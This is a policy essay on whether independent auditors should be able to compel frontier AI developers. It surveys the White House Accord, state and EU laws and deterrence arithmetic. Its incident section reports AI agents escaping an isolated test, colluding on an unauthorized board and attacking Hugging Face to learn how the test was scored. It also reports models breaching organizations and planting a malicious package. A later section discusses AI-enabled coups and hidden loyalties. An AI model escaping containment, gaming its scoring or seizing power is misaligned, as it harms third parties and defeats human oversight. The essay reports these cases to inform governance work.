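# Giving Independent Auditors Enforcement Powers over the Largest AI Developers

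## The largest AI developers and the outside checks on them in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and very few companies can build one. The American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the White House now lists under his rocket company SpaceX. Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also train large models, but American pledges and deadlines do not apply to them. Several outside organizations examine the American companies' models. Most can report what they find but can do nothing further if the company disagrees. Some reformers want to give an outside body enforcement power, which means legal authority to impose changes on a developer without its consent, through an order, a fine, the refusal of a licence or a suspension.

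The argument for giving independent auditors enforcement powers starts from the size of the companies. A dominant developer is one that builds frontier models and has so much revenue, computing power and knowledge that ordinary checks on firms, such as competitors, customers, lawsuits and the press, may not restrain it. The companies are clearly large, but whether these checks fail to restrain them is open to dispute.

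California's frontier AI law of 2025 puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, roughly 700 times that threshold. That is about $40 million an hour, which matters when setting a fine meant to deter the company. Alphabet also spent more than $50 billion on capital investment that year, mostly on servers and data centres, and has increased that spending since.

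Computing power narrows the field further. Several laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. Newer chips are faster, but no university or testing group owns a cluster on that scale. Nvidia is included alongside the developers as much because it sells most of the chips as because it makes its own models.

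Developers also know more about their models than outsiders do. They hold the models' internal parameters, the training data, the logs of behaviour in tests, and versions that nobody outside has seen. The legal publication National Law Review concludes from this gap that regulators who try to write out every technical safeguard will soon be out of date, so it may work better to make companies prove to qualified outsiders that their controls are effective. Auditors with access can narrow the knowledge gap, though they can't reduce a company's revenue or data centres, which is why much of the debate is about who gets access.

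### Evaluations, audits and permission

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might place a model in a simulated company network, instruct it to find a way in, repeat the exercise a hundred times and count the successes. An audit is an outside examination, using non-public information, of whether a developer's claims, controls and conduct meet a stated standard. A developer can fail an audit even if its model does well in an evaluation. If a developer claims that no model under test can reach the open internet, an auditor would look at how engineers set up the test machines, read the logs, ask who receives the alert when a model gets out, and check whether anybody acted on the last alert.

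Most outside work on frontier models so far has been evaluation. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for deceptive behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests, among other things, whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work.

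Anyone can test a model already on sale, within the seller's terms of use. But all four of these bodies, including the two government institutes, need the developer's agreement to examine a model before release or to read the developer's internal records. The European Commission is the main exception, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand access.

American policy continued to rely on voluntary measures through the summer of 2026. In June President Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for government reviews of advanced models by 1 August. They finished on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the reviews remained voluntary and the White House would not say whether it would publish the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. A company not invited to a briefing might have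 to decide whether to opt into rules it had never read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

### The incidents of 2026

By then the subject had become political, largely because of an attack in July. From 11 to 13 July, a large group of AI agents (systems that take actions on computers with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It had been running them in a test of hacking ability that was supposed to be isolated.

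Nolan noted in early August that OpenAI was releasing details of how the agents had coordinated. On 26 August, METR published a brief independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR interpreted the attack as mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, and less an attempt to steal the answers.

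Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack before OpenAI did, which is awkward for anyone who relies on the developer to speak up. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognize the agents as its own, and the outside investigators reported more than six weeks after it ended. Their report was still useful because it established facts about the agents' reasoning and collaboration that Hugging Face could hardly have worked out from its side of the break-in.

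Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed its own case on 30 July, reporting that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. Covering the disclosure the next day, Anadolu Agency added that one of the models had put a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that the package had run on 15 systems. The public depended on the company to come forward, and learned of the breaches about three months after the earliest of those evaluations.

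In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The White House's new AI task force responded by telling companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the developers.

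No outside evaluator raised the alarm in any of these accounts. Evaluators are less to blame for this than they may seem, because the fault in the July cases lay partly in how a company had set up and monitored its own tests. Even a perfectly accurate score for the model would not have revealed it. An auditor with access to the test machines might have noticed the faulty isolation, but one who visits once a year could easily miss a configuration error made the month after a visit.

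### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

One response was to bring in outsiders permanently. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Press reports, including Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), described it as a call to slow the development of advanced AI. Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match it.

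The appeal of embedding evaluators is clear after July. An evaluator who sits near the engineers can see a test's set-up as well as its score, and can see it while the test is running. But a company that pledges access can narrow or end it, and embedding does not itself let the evaluator stop a test or a release.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use it wherever the law allows (Kumari, *US AI accord*).

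They committed their companies to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
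2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal and external examiners and ensures that the company remedies what they find.

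The third layer is closer to an audit than most earlier outside work because it examines the company's controls, but it lacks almost everything that would make an audit demanding. National Law Review points out that the signatories did not settle who qualifies as independent, what methods the auditor must use, what the auditor must report or whether the public will see any of it. The company may pick and pay its own auditor. Kumari adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so six companies could commission six quite different examinations and all describe themselves as audited.

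Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It has no penalties or certification, and no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations over time.

Reactions to the accord depended a good deal on what people had wanted beforehand. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered a path towards a self-regulatory standard a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions of governance unanswered. National Law Review saw more value in the accord as a model for later regulation than as a regulation,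 because a duty to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but the accord still lacks a consequence for a company that fails the test.

### The deadline of 31 December

The administration then set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry the accord forward, and on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as the AI companies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might permit industry leaders to form a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

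*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which opened a 120-day period for its work. If the period started that day, it ends around 12 February 2027. At the 15 October meeting, the Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. One of the report's three subjects was "model control and accountability".

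On 3 December the Force's members met representatives of the six companies, and the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company was to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The companies would also announce a "roadmap and timeline" for their internal technical controls by that day, according to a longer extract in Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Minimum internal standards for those controls would follow by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

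An audit needs a standard to judge against, yet the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The description of the job has also changed. In September, the external examiner was to assess whether a company's controls worked, but in December the auditor was to "monitor model safety", which could mean evaluating only the model and not the company's conduct. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the deadline is for hiring an auditor and that there is no date for finishing an audit.

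The deadline has very little legal backing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding" and says the meeting "adds heft". Faisal found no clear penalty for a company that misses a date. In the autumn, the Justice Department created a separate, similarly named Super Intelligence task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations, fraudsters and other lawbreakers. Its lawyers could not prosecute a company merely for failing to hire an auditor under a voluntary accord.

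The commitment's force is therefore political. Six company chief executives or presidents put their names next to the president's, and the administration can make life difficult for a firm that embarrasses it, including through informal influence over releases. A company that publicly promises an audit and never commissions one might also face a claim that it deceived its customers, but that claim would depend on what the company told them, and the company could respond by promising less next time. These pressures may well be enough to get all six companies to hire auditors by the end of the year, because hiring one is cheap and anyone could easily see if a company had not.

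Under the accord, outside auditors can find and report faults, but they cannot require a developer to fix them. Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor discovers that a developer's agents can get out of their test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The auditor reports this to the internal team and the board committee. The committee should make sure the fault is fixed, but fixing it would delay a release worth a great deal of money, and the directors decide that the risk is tolerable. The accord gives the auditor no further step to take. Some officials hold limited powers under state and EU law, and several bills in Congress would create more.

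## What counts as an enforcement power

An auditor whose finding a board of directors has overruled could do several things next, if the law allowed them. It could publish the finding, report it to a prosecutor, or withhold a certificate that the company needs before it can sell its product. A public authority could go further and impose a fine or stop the model. Here are seven powers that an outside body might hold over a developer, roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

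1. Demand access to models, staff and records. The European Commission can require a developer to open a model for testing, including its source code.
2. Publish findings without the developer's consent. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on air accidents whether or not the aircraft's maker likes them, but it cannot order the maker to change the design.
3. Refer a suspected breach to an authority that can act on it. An American company's financial auditor must in some circumstances tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, about an illegal act that the board has left uncorrected.
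4. Withhold a certificate that the law requires. In the EU, the maker of a pacemaker cannot sell it until a private testing company, known as a notified body, has certified it.
5. Order corrective action, which is a change that the company must make to remove a deficiency. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this when it tells airlines to inspect or replace a part by a set date.
6. Impose a fine. The European Commission has fined Google billions of euros under competition law.
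7. Suspend a model. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

An auditor's power counts as enforcement if it legally compels a developer rather than only influencing it. Orders, fines and suspensions qualify. So does refusing a certificate that the law makes a condition of sale, because releasing the model without it is illegal. Publishing a damning report or referring a breach to an authority is only influence, because the developer can still lawfully release its model, at least until the authority decides to act on the referral. Refusing a voluntary certificate is also only influence, even if many customers ask for one.

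A right of access is a borderline case. A law can force a company to hand over its records and fine it for refusing, but it compels only the disclosure of information. A developer that has opened every file to an inspector can still release the model that worries the inspector. Access matters mainly because the other powers depend on it. A body that cannot examine a system can only guess what changes to order.

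### Two imaginary auditors

The scale ranks legal authority, which can be a poor guide to what a developer fears. An auditor that can publish anything it finds but has no power to compel might worry a developer more than one that can stop a model but must keep its reasons secret.

Suppose first that a model leaks one customer's files to another. In this case, publication could easily hurt the developer more than a stoppage. The publishing auditor puts the logs online. Business customers cancel and threaten legal action, and rivals quote the report to prospective buyers. If the developer loses 8.3% of a year's revenue as a result, it loses as much as it would with every product off the market for a month. The stopping auditor takes the model down without explanation, and the developer fixes the leak and returns a few weeks later with its reputation mostly intact.

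Suppose the model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Most of the people at risk have no dealings with the developer, and its customers lose nothing by staying. Publishing the auditor's findings may start a political dispute, but the model stays on sale in the meantime, and a careless report could tell people who would misuse the model what it can do. An auditor with the power to stop sales can end them the same afternoon. That power limits the developer far more here than the power to publish, and the harm is similar to those that state laws on frontier models single out.

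Over time, secrecy would weaken an auditor that has the power to stop a product. The developer could tell reporters that an unaccountable body had blocked a harmless product, and the auditor could not respond. Outsiders could not tell a justified stop from a mistaken or corrupt one, and rivals with the same fault in their models would learn nothing from the stop. Legislators might well take the power away after two or three expensive disputes.

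The power to publish anything is also stronger than it first appears, because an auditor could threaten to publish a company's training methods, and the company might give in to that threat faster than it would obey an order. Real laws prevent this by protecting trade secrets. An auditor that can only publish then depends on other people to care about what it says, while one that can stop the developer can act even if the developer and all its customers are content to carry on. That is a good reason to define enforcement by compulsion, as long as nobody treats a high place on the scale as proof of a large effect.

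### The laws in force and their penalties

In the United States, only states have passed laws on frontier models so far. The acts in California, New York and Illinois are closely related and use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Bills before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would add federal penalties. The American entries in this table follow the comparison in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

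| Law | Takes effect | Yearly outside audit | Who seeks or imposes the main penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Attorney General, in court | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Attorney General, in court | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for the safety framework and audit | Yes | Attorney General, in court | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
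| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for enforcement | No | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about the framework, and they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps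 to make a weapon of mass destruction, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evades control.

The framework must describe how the company uses third parties, and the report that accompanies each new model must state how far outside evaluators took part. Neither requirement gives an outside evaluator any legal power. Latham & Watkins describes the framework requirement as a commitment that the company writes for itself rather than a duty to undergo an audit.

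The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the definition concerns death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale, and the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 apparently involved none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to produce that deception. The state could argue that OpenAI's agents fell into this category, since the test was of hacking and not of deception. OpenAI could reply that escaping from a badly isolated test is different from deceiving the people who run it. The company might therefore have had no duty to report the best-known incident of the year through the law's main channel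 for alerting the state.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The statute gives those bodies little power to verify. Officials receive reports and the Attorney General can sue, but the act itself doesn't entitle either to test a model.

On 9 September 2026, California added two more laws, both of which regulate auditors. The first, SB 813, creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are government-approved private bodies that assess AI developers. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. No developer has to hire an IVO. If somebody sues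 a developer over harm from its model, the fact that the developer was audited to one of the law's standards is relevant in court but not conclusive. An IVO therefore cannot force a developer to do anything by withholding its approval.

The second law, AB 1405, is stricter, but only towards auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state AI law. The agency can investigate a registered auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. This gives California a real enforcement power, because it can put an auditor out of the AI audit business, while a developer that breaks SB 53 faces a $1 million penalty and keeps operating.

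This order may be sensible, because a state that intends to require audits later needs somebody competent to do them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, called the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements (MLex, 2026). Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its lawmakers told a legislative commission this year to study the licensing of AI auditors, and a licensing bill could follow in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group.

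### Illinois and New York

Illinois is the first American state to make audits of frontier developers compulsory. From January 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted copies of documents the company publishes with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no notes.

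The auditor then writes a report stating whether the company has substantially complied, explaining any material deviations, recommending improvements and assessing the company's internal controls. The auditor's role ends there. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask to see the report itself, the act still allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

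The Illinois auditor has no right of its own to publish its findings or refer a breach to anyone, and a confidentiality agreement might well forbid both. The act protects developers' safety staff who go to the authorities, but it defines them as employees, which probably excludes an outside auditor's staff. On the scale, the auditor has a right of access and no higher power. It depends on the Attorney General to enforce even that right, because it cannot take a company to court for withholding a file.

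Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's main penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The penalty clause covers a company that fails to have an audit performed, makes misleading statements, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. It does not cover receiving a bad audit report, though the report could still be important evidence. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators and that their findings may appear in enforcement actions and private litigation.

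Cooley also compares the Illinois audit with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines. There, a platform that receives a critical audit has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. Illinois also asks its auditors for recommendations, but it does not require the developer to respond to them.

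From January 2027, the Illinois act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. This resembles a licence, but the clause does not let the emergency management agency refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. If a company fails to file, the agency can charge it $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court. That comes to $365,000 a year, about what Alphabet took in every half minute in 2024. A judge might order a company that refused to file to stop operating, but the act does not provide that remedy.

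A company could also comply with the Illinois law by obeying an equivalent federal rule. The emergency management agency must first designate the rule, and the rule must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary and specifies almost nothing about what the audit involves.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and gives auditors no role. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill from May 2026, would require a yearly report from a third-party verifier, and the verifier rather than the developer would publish the summary. The verifier would also assess whether the company's redactions were legitimate and whether its public statements matched the verifier's findings. The Attorney General could read the unredacted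 report on request. The New York proposal is stronger than the Illinois law because it would give the verifier the power to publish as well as the right of access, but it still leaves every fine to the Attorney General.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a much wider range of powers. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the company correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

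Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company for failing to comply with its requests, breaching the act's other duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. If the Commission counted all of Alphabet's 2024 revenue as turnover, the maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the three American states.

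Outside experts have a defined advisory role. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. A scientific panel of independent experts can also refer a model to the AI Office, through a "qualified alert", if the model may pose an identifiable risk across the Union. Only the Commission can order a change, fine a company or have a model withdrawn.

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have used the stronger powers in these laws against a frontier developer, and most of those powers were not yet available. The New York and Illinois acts had not taken effect, and California's rules for auditors did not yet exist. California's Attorney General had been able to sue since January, but no penalty seems to have become public, and in November Singer and colleagues still described the state as beginning implementation. The Commission had held its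 enforcement powers for four months, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Italian order of 2023 remains the clearest case of an authority interrupting a leading AI product, and it was based on data protection law.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a company cares only about money and expects a gain G from breaking a rule. If the authority imposes a fine F with probability p, the company's expected profit from the breach is G − pF. The fine deters the company only if pF exceeds G.

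Suppose a developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year and now has revenue of $50 billion a year. It could release a model a month early by skipping safety work that the law requires it to finish first. A month's revenue is $50 billion divided by 12, or about $4.2 billion. The AI Act limits the fine to 3% of the previous year's turnover, which is $0.6 billion, or a little over four days of sales at current revenue. Even if the company is certain to pay the fine (p = 1), it comes out about $3.6 billion ahead.

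A suspension takes away revenue from the model, which is what the company broke the rule to gain. Suppose a new model brings in an amount g each month. Releasing it a month early gains g, while a suspension of s months, imposed with probability p, costs psg on average. The suspension deters if psg is greater than g, which means ps must be greater than 1, however much the model earns. If the company is sure the authority will act, any suspension longer than a month is enough, but if the chance is one in four, the suspension must last more than four months.

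This result assumes that the company would obey a withdrawal order and that it finds the threat of one believable. The AI Act backs such an order with the same capped fine, so a developer willing to defy the Commission openly could treat the order as another $0.6 billion bill, at least the first time. An authority may also hesitate to switch off a service that hospitals and banks rely on, and a company that expects it to hesitate will set p close to zero.

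The $4.2 billion figure overstates the gain, perhaps by a lot, because most customers would have paid for the older model that month anyway and running the new one costs money. Suppose the early release raises the month's revenue by 10% and the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar. It then gains about $0.17 billion, and a $0.6 billion fine deters it if the chance of being fined is above roughly 28%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the European fine may be adequate for a modest head start. If the new customers stay for a year and bring in the same profit every month, the gain rises to about $2 billion, and the fine is again too small at any probability. Whether the fine is adequate therefore depends largely on whether customers who switch for a better model tend to stay, and in a race between a few companies, each has reason to expect that its new customers will.

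The American state penalties are too small under all of these assumptions. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than 160 times the $1 million maximum for a first violation.

A company also pays legal costs L and may suffer reputational losses R, so the condition becomes p(F + L + R) > G. In the original example, at p = 1, these extra costs would have to exceed $3.6 billion, or about 7% of a year's revenue. Legal fees alone would hardly reach that amount, but lost business might if customers hear about the breach. A small fine with a detailed public finding may therefore deter more than a larger one settled quietly. Legal costs can also help the developer, because a state Attorney General who must spend several million dollars to recover one million may bring very few cases, which lowers p.

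Repeated fines help if the authority can impose them quickly. Seven European fines of $0.6 billion would just exceed the $4.2 billion gain. Under the Illinois schedule, reaching the same total would take about 1,390 violations, and the penalty clause does not specify whether each day of a continuing breach counts as a new one. Another approach is to confiscate the gain and add a fine. If G is the gain and p is the chance of being caught, the fine needs to exceed only G(1 − p)/p, which is zero when the company is certain to be caught and G when the chance is one half. The caps in the American and European laws rule this out when the gain is in the billions.

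Becker's condition describes a company that would break any law whenever doing so was profitable. Real companies often comply with rules even when the penalties are trivial, because their executives dislike being lawbreakers, their employees might resign or report violations, and large customers and government buyers ask about compliance. The small state fines may work fairly well on a developer that mostly intends to obey, but they offer little protection against one that has decided a month's lead matters more than its reputation.

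## The balance-of-power argument, premise by premise

The main argument for giving an auditor enforcement powers is that a developer's power needs another power to balance it. In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu observed that anyone who holds power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws*, he concluded that "power should be a check to power".

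Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving, which lets a body make or amend rules, from the power of rejecting, which lets it only annul what another body has decided. He wanted hereditary nobles to have only the power of rejecting on taxation, because somebody might gain a great deal by corrupting them. He also thought Rome was wrong to let its tribunes, the officials who protected the common people, halt the executive as well as legislation.

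Forty years later James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution on similar grounds in *Federalist No. 51*, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He argued that each branch of government needs the legal means to resist the others, and that its officials need a personal motive to do so. He added that judges whose pay depended on the legislature would be independent in name only.

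Montesquieu and Madison were writing about parts of a government. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith applied a similar idea to companies in 1952, in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). He argued that in industries with only a few sellers, the restraint on a company came from those it bargained with, such as large customers and trade unions, and he called this countervailing power. Economists had expected the restraint to come from competitors. American steel companies still worked their men 72 hours a week in the early 1920s, and in Galbraith's account the companies' power gave rise to the steelworkers' union. Grocery chains restrained food producers by threatening to take a huge order elsewhere or to make the goods themselves.

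In Galbraith's theory, a strong company tends to create its own opposition, because whoever organizes against it can win a share of its profits. He admitted that this can fail when the weaker side is unable to organize, or when demand is so strong that a seller can ignore any one customer. Both limits matter for AI. The people a dangerous model might harm are scattered, mostly don't know they are at risk, and would earn nothing by organizing, so a law would have to create a counterweight for them.

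In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that unchecked power is wrong even when nobody abuses it. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests into account. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit's remedy is to give people an effective way to contest the decisions that affect them. On this view, even a well-meaning AI developer may have too much power.

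Applied to frontier AI, the argument has five premises:

1. A few developers hold power over other people that those people cannot contest.
2. Competition, courts, voters, boards and employees do not check that power enough.
3. A body that can only report does not fill the gap, and a body that can compel would.
4. Such a body could hold its own against the developer.
5. Its power would be less dangerous than the power it checks.

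The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely and independent of the others should give the whole argument only about a one in three chance of being right (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The premises aren't really independent, and an auditor with enforcement powers might be worth having for more ordinary reasons, such as product safety. But a reader who finds the first two premises convincing can easily forget that the argument also depends on the other three.

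### Do developers hold power that others cannot contest?

The Hugging Face attack is a small example of what Pettit had in mind. OpenAI decided how to isolate its hacking test, and Hugging Face bore some of the risk. Hugging Face could complain or sue afterwards, but it could not contest the test beforehand because it didn't know about it.

Much of the literature on AI and concentrated power concerns far worse dangers. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. The report focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, the research group that published it, says in its summary that the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

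Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. An army needs soldiers and a ministry needs civil servants, and any of them may refuse an order. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove this check, and the report describes three ways that might happen. The people in charge could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a model that appears to serve everyone, or a few officials or executives could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and more government oversight of frontier projects. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

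The obvious objection is that this premise is a forecast. Today's developers have no soldiers, and they depend on governments for permits, electricity and protection from foreign spies. A government that feared a coup could arrest the executives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that people can remain in control of it. If they are right, legislators will have time to respond to abuses as they occur and needn't build a counterweight in advance. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong raised another difficulty. Anyone who relied on AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it, so the AI might end up with the power itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt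 by a careless one more dangerous for everybody else.

A supporter can reply that the premise doesn't depend on coups, because a developer already decides more or less alone how much risk to impose on strangers, as Hugging Face learned in July. That seems right to me, but this problem is smaller than a coup and so justifies a more limited remedy.

 A rule about how to isolate test machines, with a modest fine behind it, might be enough.

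The coup scenario would justify a much stronger auditor, but it also limits what an auditor could do. A company able to overthrow a government would be unlikely to obey an auditor's order, so the auditor would have to find the hidden loyalty or the exclusive access before the model was capable enough to help carry out a coup. Heads of state are also among the likely plotters, so an auditor who answers to the president could make a presidential coup easier while guarding against one by a company.

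### Do the existing checks fail?

Developers do compete. In March 2024 Anthropic took first place from OpenAI on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI regained it within weeks, and Google took it in August. A company that can lose the lead twice in half a year can't easily overcharge its customers or sell them a bad product for long.

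Competition protects customers who can switch developers, however, and the victim of a cyberattack is often not a customer. Competition can even increase the risk to such people, because a developer that might lose its lead through a month's delay has a reason to shorten its safety work. Large customers could in principle use their buying power, as Galbraith's grocery chains did, to demand safer models, but they would mostly demand protection for themselves. They also have little leverage when buyers are competing for access to the best model.

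Antitrust law can stop developers from merging and break up a company that abuses a monopoly, but it is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, about two years before ChatGPT came out. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025, without breaking up the company. Splitting a developer in two would reduce the power of its executives, which is what people worried about coups want. But it would also leave two companies racing instead of one, and neither would necessarily test its models more carefully.

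Liability looks more promising. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a first violation of California's frontier AI law. Lawsuits also let a victim's lawyers demand internal documents, and they don't require anyone to write detailed technical rules in advance.

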